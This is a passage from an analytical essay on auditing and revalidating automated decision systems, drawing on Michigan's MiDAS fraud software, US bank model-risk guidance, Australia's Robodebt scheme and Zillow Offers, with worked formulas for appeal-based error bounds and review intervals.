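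The agency's own reversals are similarly ambiguous. It said that in most of them the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the software was right about the overpayment and wrong about the fraud. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often didn't, so some of the claimants whose findings were reversed may have worked in weeks when they reported no income. Those findings were still unjustified, because the evidence for them was poor.

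### What 3,000 appeals can prove about 40,000 findings

Suppose a system makes 40,000 fraud findings, 3,000 people appeal, and judges overturn 92% of the appealed findings, all because the facts were wrong. That is 2,760 wrong findings, or 6.9% of the total. The other 240 appealed findings were right. Nobody has checked the remaining 37,000, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 6.9% to 99.4%. With N findings, A appeals and a share r overturned on the facts, the limits are

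rA/N ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − (1 − r)A/N

If judges overturned only 60% of the 2,760 on the facts and the rest on procedural grounds, the lower limit falls to 4.1%.

Appeals alone don't show whether the unappealed findings were right. An official defending the system can say that appeals have shown only 6.9% of all findings to be wrong, but treating that as the error rate assumes that people who don't appeal accept the finding. A critic can apply the 92% error rate among appealed findings to all of them, which assumes that people who don't appeal resemble those who do.

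It is hard to know in advance whether appealed findings are wrong more or less often than the rest. People who know they cheated have less reason to appeal, which would make appealed findings wrong more often. But some people never saw the questionnaire, and many of them would not have seen the notice either. MiDAS treated their failure to reply as fraud, so the findings against them had the weakest evidence and were the least likely to be appealed.

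Michigan's real figures are close to the invented ones. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, and nobody appealed another 62,784, so only about 7% of cases went to appeal. Without the later review, no one could have told from these appeals whether the other 93% were sound. The review found that most were not. It also found that the 92% would have been a fair estimate for the computer-only findings, where the rate was 85%, but a bad one for findings that involved an investigator, where it was 44%.

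### How notices and phone lines suppress complaints

State auditors examined 60 fraud findings for their April 2016 report. Of these, 46 were against 22 claimants who had not replied to the agency's request for information. The agency had not told them that not replying could lead to a fraud finding. Their penalties totaled $184,795, or about $8,400 per claimant. The auditors accepted that the agency's attempts to reach these claimants had met state and federal requirements. An agency can therefore comply with the rules on notice and still make most of its fraud findings against people it has not heard from.

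Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. Some had moved, and the agency did not follow up properly when letters came back. Those who did receive a notice found a standard sentence accusing them of misleading the agency or concealing information, with no details of what they had done, which made it difficult to write an effective protest.

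Gilman writes that the agency left over 90% of calls to its help line unanswered, but the figure comes from a court ruling made when the judges were still relying on the claimants' allegations. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that when callers asked about a fraud decision or an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Her unit therefore heard from people who disputed their debts, but it had no part in deciding whether the debts were valid. State auditors were still reporting on misdirected calls in February 2020, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

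The appeal rate can be very low if claimants drop out at each stage. If half of claimants see the notice, half of those understand it, and 30% of those who understand it appeal, only 7.5% appeal. At that rate, 40,000 findings would lead to 3,000 appeals, even if every finding were wrong.

An agency can also pressure the people who decide appeals. Gilman cites a Detroit Free Press report that agency managers repeatedly complained to a senior official of the hearing system, and that the official then pressured judges who had been too critical of MiDAS.

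### Turning appeals into a measurement

The first step is to record a reason for every reversal, as the agency did in its 2017 review. Apart from the averaging cases, 15% of reversals came after the agency reached a claimant and learned something new, 7.5% came from information that arrived after the decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment. Each reason calls for a different repair. Averaging has to stop, late information is a reason to wait longer before deciding, and in the 15%, someone should probably have phoned the claimant before the decision. The agency could have started this list with the first appeals it lost under MiDAS. The list should also include procedural losses, because a hundred dismissals for notices without reasons are good evidence that the notices are inadequate.

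The log should also identify the rule behind each finding, so that analysts can compare reversal rates between rules. Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 findings in the invented example came from unanswered questionnaires and 10,000 from answers. If people appeal 4% of the first group and 18% of the second, the second group accounts for 1,800 of the 3,000 appeals but only a quarter of the findings. The overall reversal rate would then mostly reflect findings based on answers. A rule with many findings and hardly any appeals therefore needs more checking, though it may look the least controversial.

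Analysts should group reversals by the date of the original finding, because a backlog can delay a hearing by months. If they use the hearing date, reversals caused by a bad rule that starts in October may not show up until the next summer, mixed with reversals of findings made under older rules. They should track the appeal rate separately, because news coverage can increase appeals even when the system hasn't gotten worse.

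MiDAS was so bad that 20 decided appeals would have been good reason to investigate it, though too few to estimate its error rate. If judges normally upheld half of all fraud findings, the chance that they would uphold two or fewer out of 20 is about one in 5,000.

Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of cases nobody appealed. For each case, an investigator contacts the claimant and the employer, gets weekly wage records and decides without relying on the original finding. At the reversal rate the agency eventually found, it would have reversed about 42 of 50 computer-only findings sampled from the first month. It could have learned this by early 2014 with a few weeks of work, but it had just laid off most of the people who could have done it.

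Finally, an organisation can survey a random sample of the people who gave up, meaning those who did not reply, did not protest or simply paid. It can contact them by post and phone, because the online account may be the reason they did not object. It should ask whether they saw the notice, what they thought it accused them of, whether they tried to call and why they stopped. Some will admit that they cheated, though probably fewer than actually did. The survey can still show whether a lack of complaints is evidence that the decisions were right. The organisation can also count returned letters, unopened online messages and abandoned calls, which costs less than a survey and can start in the first week.

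Staff need a formal way to dispute findings, as claimants have in appeals. Geskey's advice went to one or two directors and had no lasting effect. Clayton Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, testified that he and Geskey had also looked into a claim that the agency tended to treat all overpayments as fraud, and "did not find that to be the case". The later reversals suggest that the claim was largely right. If they had reviewed a sample of overpayment cases and written up the result, others could have checked it. The agency could also have let staff flag findings they disagreed with and required a count of the flags, so that no employee had to persuade a director alone.

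### When the world did change: 2020

During the pandemic, MiDAS faced conditions that its builders had not planned for. About 3.5 million Michigan workers filed nearly 6 million claims, according to Dale (2023), then the agency's director. In March 2020, the federal CARES Act created temporary unemployment programmes, including one for self-employed people, who have no employer to report their wages, so record matching has little data to check their claims against.

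When MiDAS received conflicting information on an ordinary claim, it could stop payment and send a questionnaire. In its reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that it had not programmed the software for issues unique to CARES Act claims. Since August 2015, only trained staff could make fraud findings. This was a sensible response to the first failure, but it worked only if there were few enough suspicious claims for them to examine.

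During the pandemic, criminals across the country filed unemployment claims in other people's names. Gilman cites a federal estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of US unemployment benefits in that period, or 11% to 15% of the total, so Michigan's software cannot explain the whole problem. On 27 May 2020, two months after the CARES Act, Michigan's unemployment agency warned residents in *UIA Warns of Imposter Unemployment Claims* (2020) and said it was suspending some payments. By then its director was Steve Gray, who had co-written the 2015 memo to the Labor Department.

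Appeals could not have revealed this failure, because a person who wrongly receives money has no reason to appeal. The victim of an impostor can complain, but may not know that the claim exists. Michigan therefore asked people who suspected a false claim in their name to contact the agency. Appeals will reveal far more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments, so managers who respond only to appeals may keep making it easier to pay the wrong people. To check payments, an agency needs to draw a separate random sample and confirm that each claimant exists and made the claim.

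Honest claimants also received money by mistake. *Audit Finds $3.9B In UIA Overpayments* (Small Business Association of Michigan, 2021) reports that state auditors estimated the agency had paid $3.9 billion to 347,437 people whom it later judged ineligible, or 13% of the $29.4 billion in federal money the auditors examined. The auditors blamed the agency for the payments and thought it was unlikely to recover the money. In this period too, the agency did not address problems its own staff had raised, nor those raised by federal officials.

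The agency also made the opposite error and set penalties too low, which people seldom complain about either. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later audit of a 20-month period found that this happened at least 49% of the time, perhaps missing out on $840 million, because the agency had not programmed the software correctly.

### Lawsuits, settlements and a replacement

Ending automatic fraud findings did not undo the earlier ones. A lawyer for wrongly accused claimants told a state court that Michigan was still taking some of her clients' wages and tax refunds despite a federal order, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawyer to judge*. The first federal lawsuit was settled in February 2017. The settlement required human review of the computer's fraud cases, gave claimants a chance to respond before collection, and ended the averaging of wages, according to Bridge Michigan. By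 the time the agency finished its own review that August, almost four years after MiDAS launched, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

In a second federal case, the district court ruled in 2021 that the claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey could continue. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023) that both officials were immune from those claims. Only four claimants were left by then. The agency had given each of them notices and a right to appeal months or years before it took any money, and the court found that no earlier decision had clearly made such a procedure unlawful. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution.

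The ruling gives legal weight to the existence of an appeal process. But whether that process can reveal a faulty system depends on how many people find out in time that they can appeal and manage to do so.

Two companies that had worked on MiDAS settled with the four claimants in 2024 for $180,000 in total, and both said they would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. A class action begun against the agency in 2015 also produced a $20 million settlement in 2024. Gilman reports that another settlement, of $55 million for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals were over, was awaiting final approval in April 2025. Claimants were still in court in 2025 over whether the state had broken the 2017 agreement.

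In December 2023, ten years after MiDAS launched, the agency was designing a replacement, according to its announcement *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023). Dale wrote that month that the agency had had 11 directors in 11 years. With that much turnover, a warning that only the director has heard is likely to be lost when the director leaves, which is a good reason to build the log of reversals into the new software.

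## When to revalidate: fixed dates, trigger events and expiry

Michigan's unemployment agency had evidence against MiDAS for well over a year before it stopped the automatic fraud findings. An organisation can shorten such a delay by deciding at launch when it will revalidate a model, meaning test again whether it is fit for its stated use. It can set a date for the review or name events that trigger one. It can also approve the model for a limited time, after which nobody may use it without a new approval.

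### How long each rule leaves an error running

If a bank reviews a model every January and the world changes at a random time of year, the next review comes six months later on average, and up to twelve months later. If reviews are T months apart, the average delay is T/2 months.

This assumes that each review takes place and notices the change. If reviews are T apart and each does so with probability q, the average wait is T(1/q − 1/2). An annual review with an even chance of noticing a change takes 18 months on average to notice it, so a careless review can delay detection more than a late one.

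A trigger is an event or measurement that requires an organisation to re-examine a model, such as a new law, a new data supplier or an error rate above a set limit. Suppose a reliable annual review, used alone, finds harmful changes after six months on average. If triggers catch 70% of those changes after about a month and the other 30% wait for the review, the average wait falls to about two and a half months (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6).

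Triggers fail when nobody has the job of watching for them. A lawyer who reads a new law on payment holidays may not know that the credit model assumes there are none, and the model's owner may not read new laws. The average wait for a review then goes back to six months. If the organisation dropped its annual review because it had triggers, the wait has no upper limit. Each trigger needs a named person to watch for it, and a deputy. The organisation can test its triggers once a year by picking a few events that should have led to a review and checking whether they did.

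Triggers also differ in which changes they cover. Revalidation is easy to enforce when a team retrains a model or changes its code, because the team knows it has done so. But drift can occur without any change to the model, so a trigger based on model changes can miss it.

When a model's approval expires, the model stops running until someone renews it, whereas a model with a fixed review date keeps running if the review is missed. With fixed dates, if staff miss one annual review in five, the average wait between a change and the next review rises from six months to nine. If approval expires after twelve months, no change can go unexamined for longer than a year. But a late renewal can also stop a sound model, and a hospital or bank then needs another way to do the work. If managers routinely grant extensions to avoid this, models can again keep running without review.

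### What US bank supervisors asked for in 2011

For 15 years, US bank supervisors had detailed written guidance on how a bank should keep checking its models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it in 2011 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It followed the 2008 financial crisis, before which many banks had relied on risk models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress.

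The supervisors wanted the model validated by people who had not built or used it and had no stake in the result. The validators also needed the expertise to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Validation had three parts: an evaluation of the model's design and assumptions, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of the model's forecasts with what happened.

Monitoring was meant to show whether changes in products, customers or markets had made a new model necessary. It included counting overrides, cases where staff set aside the model's output. The supervisors took frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as a sign that the model needed revision. Michigan's agency had no comparable measure of how often its staff disagreed with MiDAS.

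Value-at-risk, a forecast of trading losses, can be compared with results. Suppose a bank's model puts the chance of losing more than $10 million in a day at 1%. The bank should expect two or three such losses in 250 trading days. If there are ten, either the model is wrong or the bank has had a year that would occur by chance about once in 4,000 years, assuming the days are independent. The supervisors also told banks to check whether the bad days clustered, because a cluster can show that the model reacts too slowly to a change in the market.

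SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year. The review could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough. The supervisors also called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval", without saying how long, and expected banks to validate material changes to a model. In effect, the guidance combined scheduled reviews with trigger events but set no expiry date for a validation.

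Fixed revalidation dates mattered because a bank can't rely on its own staff to question a model's results. The supervisors warned that model users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage, much as people who wrongly receive a benefit rarely appeal. They also considered validation important in good times, when risk estimates can become too optimistic.

### The April 2026 replacement

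On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance is much shorter and does not call for annual reviews. Under it, a bank judges each model by its inherent risk, such as its complexity and data quality, and by its materiality, meaning how much business depends on it and for what purpose. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

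Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists what the agencies removed or loosened. The main differences for revalidation are these:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant to | Banks with assets of $1 billion or more | Banks with assets above $30 billion |
| Timing | Review at least once a year; full validation at a fixed interval | Depends on the model's purpose, method and rate of change, and on the data |
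| Independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to be objective; structure matters less than rigour |
| Overrides and early-warning measures | Covered in detail | Left out |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They can therefore still act against a bank that neglects a model, but an examiner has to show that the neglect was unsafe, whereas under a fixed schedule an overdue review would have been enough.

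SR 11-7 was also guidance, but banks treated it as close to binding, so the change is larger in practice than on paper. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its AI, regardless of what the new text omits.

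### Why logic trees fall outside the definition

SR 26-2 covers only complex methods that rely on statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and any deterministic rule-based software whose design and use don't rely on such theory.

If a bank ran a system like MiDAS, most of it would probably fall outside this definition. Dividing a quarter's wages by 13 is simple arithmetic, and a logic tree that turns a ticked box into a fraud finding is a deterministic rule. SR 11-7 may not have covered the logic tree either, because "fraud" is not a quantitative estimate. However, the supervisors said that approaches outside their definition still needed rigorous controls. The 2026 text makes the exclusion explicit, and Orrick expects some banks to remove simple rule-based systems from their lists of models.

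The exclusion depends on where a rule came from, which has little to do with how it can fail. The rule that more than two credit enquiries in two months mean high risk could come from a manager's experience or from a statistical analysis of past data. Only the analysis would clearly base the rule on statistical theory, but another lender's marketing checks would cause the same errors in either case.

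Rule-based software is easier to read than a statistical model, so its design can reasonably get lighter validation. Its outcomes still need checking, because the rules in MiDAS were readable from the start and still produced bad outcomes. The agencies say that a bank's general risk management should govern tools that fall outside the definition of a model. A bank that takes this seriously will keep its rule-based systems in the same inventory as its models, with an owner and a review date for each.

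### Should banks keep a fixed annual cycle?

Cost is the main argument for dropping annual validation. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks (those with assets of up to $30 billion) that it did not require annual validation (*Model Risk Management*, 2025). It reported that some banks had taken "fixed interval" to mean a year, and that even small, simple banks had run full validations annually or hired their own modelling teams.

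A uniform cycle can also spend too many reviews on less important models. Suppose a bank has 100 models and enough staff for 100 reviews a year. If it reviews every model annually, a change waits six months on average for a review. The bank could instead review its ten most important models every three months and the other 90 every 18 months, which also takes 100 reviews a year. The average wait would fall to six weeks for the important models and rise to nine months for the rest.

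This works only if the bank knows which ten models are important, and that can change without anyone noticing. A model built for a small pilot may be deciding half the bank's loans two years later. An annual date makes the bank check again even if nobody has seen a reason to. It also protects reviewers from managers who would rather spend the money elsewhere, because reviewers would struggle to prove that an interval the bank chose for itself is too long. Orrick advises banks to reconsider policies built around fixed validation cycles, so many intervals will probably get longer.

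SR 11-7 called for an annual review, which could be brief, and much of the burden came from confusing it with an annual validation. The agencies could have kept a short yearly check on whether a model's use, data and importance had changed, and let banks decide how often to repeat the full validation. That would have removed most of the burden and still limited how long a change could go unexamined.

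### Generative and agentic AI in banks

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing text or estimates, out of SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Rapid change is normally a reason to review a model more often. But SR 11-7 was written for conventional statistical models, and the American Banker article accepts that applying it rigidly to language models had slowed careful projects. It objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another.

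In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They had still not issued it by mid-May, according to Orrick (2026). Supervisors began questioning banks without waiting for the request. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

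The OCC took a more concrete step on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more powerful systems. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when something material changes, and may base the frequency of its checks on the possible consequences and the rate of change. The framework sets no schedule and no enforceable standard.

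The OCC's guidance (2026) offers a better test of what deserves attention than the definition in SR 26-2. The OCC tells examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By that reasoning, even a simple logic tree needs regular revalidation if it can freeze a customer's account.

### Duties in four other regimes

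The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties, but they do not apply yet. Its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

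The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The 2024 memorandum it replaced had required a human review at least once a year, while M-25-21 calls for periodic review. The bank supervisors made much the same change a year later.

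Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government amended it in June 2025. It covers rule-based systems as well as statistical ones, so a Canadian federal version of MiDAS would need an impact assessment and scheduled monitoring of its outcomes.

In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a medical device agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it and what result it must achieve. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan makes it easier to retrain a model that has gone out of date, but it only permits changes, and makers don't have to submit one.

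| Regime | Who checks | How often | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider (developer), with information from deployers | Throughout the system's life, under a written plan; a new assessment after a substantial modification | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system; authorities can impose fines |
| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency that uses the system | Periodically, with no set interval | The agency must stop a use that does not meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |
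| Canada's directive | The department that uses the system | On a schedule the department sets, and when the system's function or scope changes | The department must put it right; the Treasury Board can impose consequences |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer | At each planned change | The manufacturer may not release a change that fails its test; other significant changes need new authorisation |

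In all four regimes, the organisation that sells or uses the model does most of the checking. Expiry plays a small part. Certificates that the EU act requires from an outside assessor last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, but providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess themselves and need no certificate. The EU's new assessment and the FDA's tests start when someone changes the model, so people have to rely on monitoring to notice when the world has changed but the model hasn't.

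### Choosing an interval

An organisation can work out a sensible interval from three estimates: how often harmful changes happen, how much harm each month of error does, and what a review costs. Short intervals cost more in reviews and long ones cost more in undetected errors. If C is the cost of a review, H the harm per month and M the average number of months between harmful changes, the average monthly cost of reviewing every T months is about

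C/T + HT/(2M)

The first term is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm per month multiplied by the average wait of T/2, spread over the M months between changes. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

T = √(2CM/H)

The procedure has five steps, here with the lender whose steady earners began to default at 15% instead of 5%:

1. Estimate how often something makes the model wrong. The assumption register and a list of past changes in law, data and products are good places to start. Suppose it happens once every 36 months.
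2. Estimate the harm per month, including harm to customers. The lender had 80 unexpected defaults a month. If each costs £600 more than a default it had planned for, the harm is £48,000 a month.
3. Estimate the cost of a review that would notice the change. Suppose it is £24,000.
4. Calculate the interval. √(2 × 24,000 × 36/48,000) is √36, or six months.
5. Check the worst case. A change just after a review would run for six months and cost £288,000. If the lender could not bear that, or would be ashamed to explain it to its customers, it should choose a shorter interval.

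If the lender adds triggers that catch two-thirds of harmful changes after a month, the reviews have to find only one change every 108 months. The formula then gives a review interval of about ten months.

| Arrangement | Reviews, per month | Errors, per month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every 12 months, no triggers | £2,000 | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Review every 6 months, no triggers | £4,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 |
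| Review every 10 months, triggers watched | £2,400 | £3,100 | £5,500 |
| Review every 10 months, triggers ignored | £2,400 | £6,700 | £9,100 |

The triggers save £2,500 a month compared with six-monthly reviews alone, so the lender can justify paying someone up to that amount each month to watch them. If nobody watches them, the lender is worse off than if it had never relied on triggers, because it has lengthened the interval between reviews and the triggers don't protect it.

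The inputs are guesses, but the interval doesn't need to be exact. Reviewing either every three months or every twelve would cost £10,000 a month, only 25% more than the best interval. Misjudging the harm also has a limited effect, because even if the true figure is four times as high, the best interval is only halved.

Reviews should be far enough apart to collect the evidence they need. If a hospital takes five months to collect enough judged cases, a monthly accuracy review will mostly cover the same cases again, and the money would be better spent on judging more cases. The first review should also come early, whatever date the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the model was right at launch. For a system like MiDAS, checking 50 findings after the first month would have been more useful than any later scheduled review.

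## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the system

A model can keep running after a review shows it is wrong if the finding never reaches anyone willing and able to stop it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits, is an unusually well-documented example. Government lawyers doubted its legality in 2014, before it began, but the government didn't give up its central method until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced what happened to the warnings.

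### Five years of warnings about Robodebt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law governing them. Human Services had long compared the income people declared each fortnight with the yearly figures employers gave the tax office. Staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and contacted employers if necessary.

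Robodebt replaced most of this investigation with software. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result. As in Michigan, averaging could make honest claimants look as if they had hidden income. It also conflicted with Australian law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

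In 2014 Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Most of the warnings below come from the same summary. The Law Society Journal dates the first legal advice to November.

| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
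| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Human Services keeps developing the proposal |
| January 2015 | Social Services tells Human Services that the law would have to change | Human Services removes the references to averaging from a briefing for ministers |
| February 2015 | The briefing still mentions a change in the law | In March, a Cabinet paper states that no legislation is needed |
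| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot do not respond | A draft brief on the results does not go to the head of Human Services |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reports that staff lack the information to establish debts properly | Her managers; she emails the department's head a year later, also without effect |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, writes to the minister | The minister improves the process but keeps averaging |
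| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice | Officials stop work on the request |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor changes its method |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, criticises the scheme's legal basis at a conference | The head of Human Services gets a summary that evening; nobody seeks outside advice |
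| August 2018 | A law firm advises Social Services that averaging is not permissible | The advice remains a draft, though the department pays for it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that a court challenge has good prospects | The department takes five months to consult the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The minister hears five weeks later and orders a stop on 8 November |

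The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. On that view it took about 18 months from launch to recognise the problem and almost three years more to act on it.

### Why the warnings stopped

The tribunal reviewed individual debts, and a minister later told Parliament that the Royal Commission had found at least 424 relevant cases, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The manager of Human Services' appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, The New Daily (2023) reported. That is about 33 decisions each, on top of their other work. But the manager did send the department's chief lawyer summaries of the cases on averaging in April and May 2017, so volume was not the main obstacle.

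The rulings had little effect partly because the tribunal did not publish decisions made at that level. Human Services could correct one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times points out that an appeal would have made the legal argument public.

Legal advice also stayed with the people who had reason to dislike it. Social Services commonly shared advice only on request, and its lawyers let the officials who had asked for an opinion decide what to do with it. In September 2017 Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services since before the scheme began, became head of Social Services. After that, any objection from Social Services, the department responsible for the law, would have gone to the person who had run the scheme.

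The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was outside both departments but depended on them for evidence. In early 2017 Social Services got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". It gave the Ombudsman this opinion but withheld the one from 2014. The Ombudsman's staff asked again after Human Services supplied the February 2015 briefing, which mentioned a change in the law. Social Services then produced the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), found this explanation untrue.

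Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with its operation. The Ombudsman's report that April criticised many practical faults but accepted that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Human Services then resumed the scheme, and ministers cited the report against critics. Human Services could therefore pause the scheme, but nobody had required a reliable answer about its legality before it restarted.

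### The cost and the later findings

The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion in debts. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt demands, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

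Recipients shared about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, Scott Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

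### Zillow Offers closes within months

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes at prices based partly on its own forecasts, then renovated and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021 this business, Zillow Offers, bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 17 October news broke that Zillow had paused new offers, which the company blamed on a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

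In its results that day, Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, because it had paid more that quarter than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it was still going to buy. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter.

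Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected and that expansion would make earnings too volatile. The company also said that a business large enough to be consistently profitable would need too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Forecasting was therefore one of several reasons for closing the home-buying business, and a company that could raise more money or tolerate larger swings in earnings might have kept going with the same forecasts.

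### Does bearing the cost make an organisation faster?

One explanation for the contrast is that an organisation notices errors faster when they lose it money and it learns the outcomes within months. Zillow lost money on each home it had overpriced, and soon discovered the mistake when it resold the home. Human Services counted a wrong debt as a saving until someone overturned it, and Michigan's agency similarly collected penalties from wrong fraud findings. People who could not find an old payslip often sent no correction.

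An organisation that loses money from a model's errors may still notice them too late. Banks bore losses from bad risk models in the 2008 crisis, but the models had looked sound for years beforehand. An organisation can also stop a system without losing money first. The University of Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts within a month because nurses dealing with too many alerts could reach a committee with the power to pause them.

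Zillow also had less to admit, because it could stop buying homes without reopening past purchases. But ending income averaging exposed the Australian government to refunds for years of debts. That liability grew with every new debt, which made stopping both more urgent and more embarrassing. Zillow also had a profitable website business, and accounting rules required it to recognise expected losses on its unsold homes. Robodebt was a Cabinet decision with savings already in the budget, and the minister for Human Services in 2017 believed he had to carry it out.

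Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Zillow may also have been slower to respond than it looks. Its home-buying segment had lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, but the company had always said that profits would come only at scale, and bad forecasts are harder to recognise when managers expect losses.

### Disaster incubation and normalisation of deviance

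In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner drew on official accident reports to describe an incubation period before a disaster, when events that contradict an organisation's beliefs accumulate without anyone connecting them. Information is spread among several groups, insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders, and a more visible problem takes up everyone's attention.

Turner's theory predicts that when a model is in routine use, several people will each hold part of the evidence while managers work on a more visible problem. Robodebt fits this well, because in 2017 the minister, a consulting firm and the Ombudsman spent much of their effort on practical faults such as the letters and the website while income averaging continued.

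The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed, killing seven people. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan argued that they were mostly following the rules, under pressure to keep flying.

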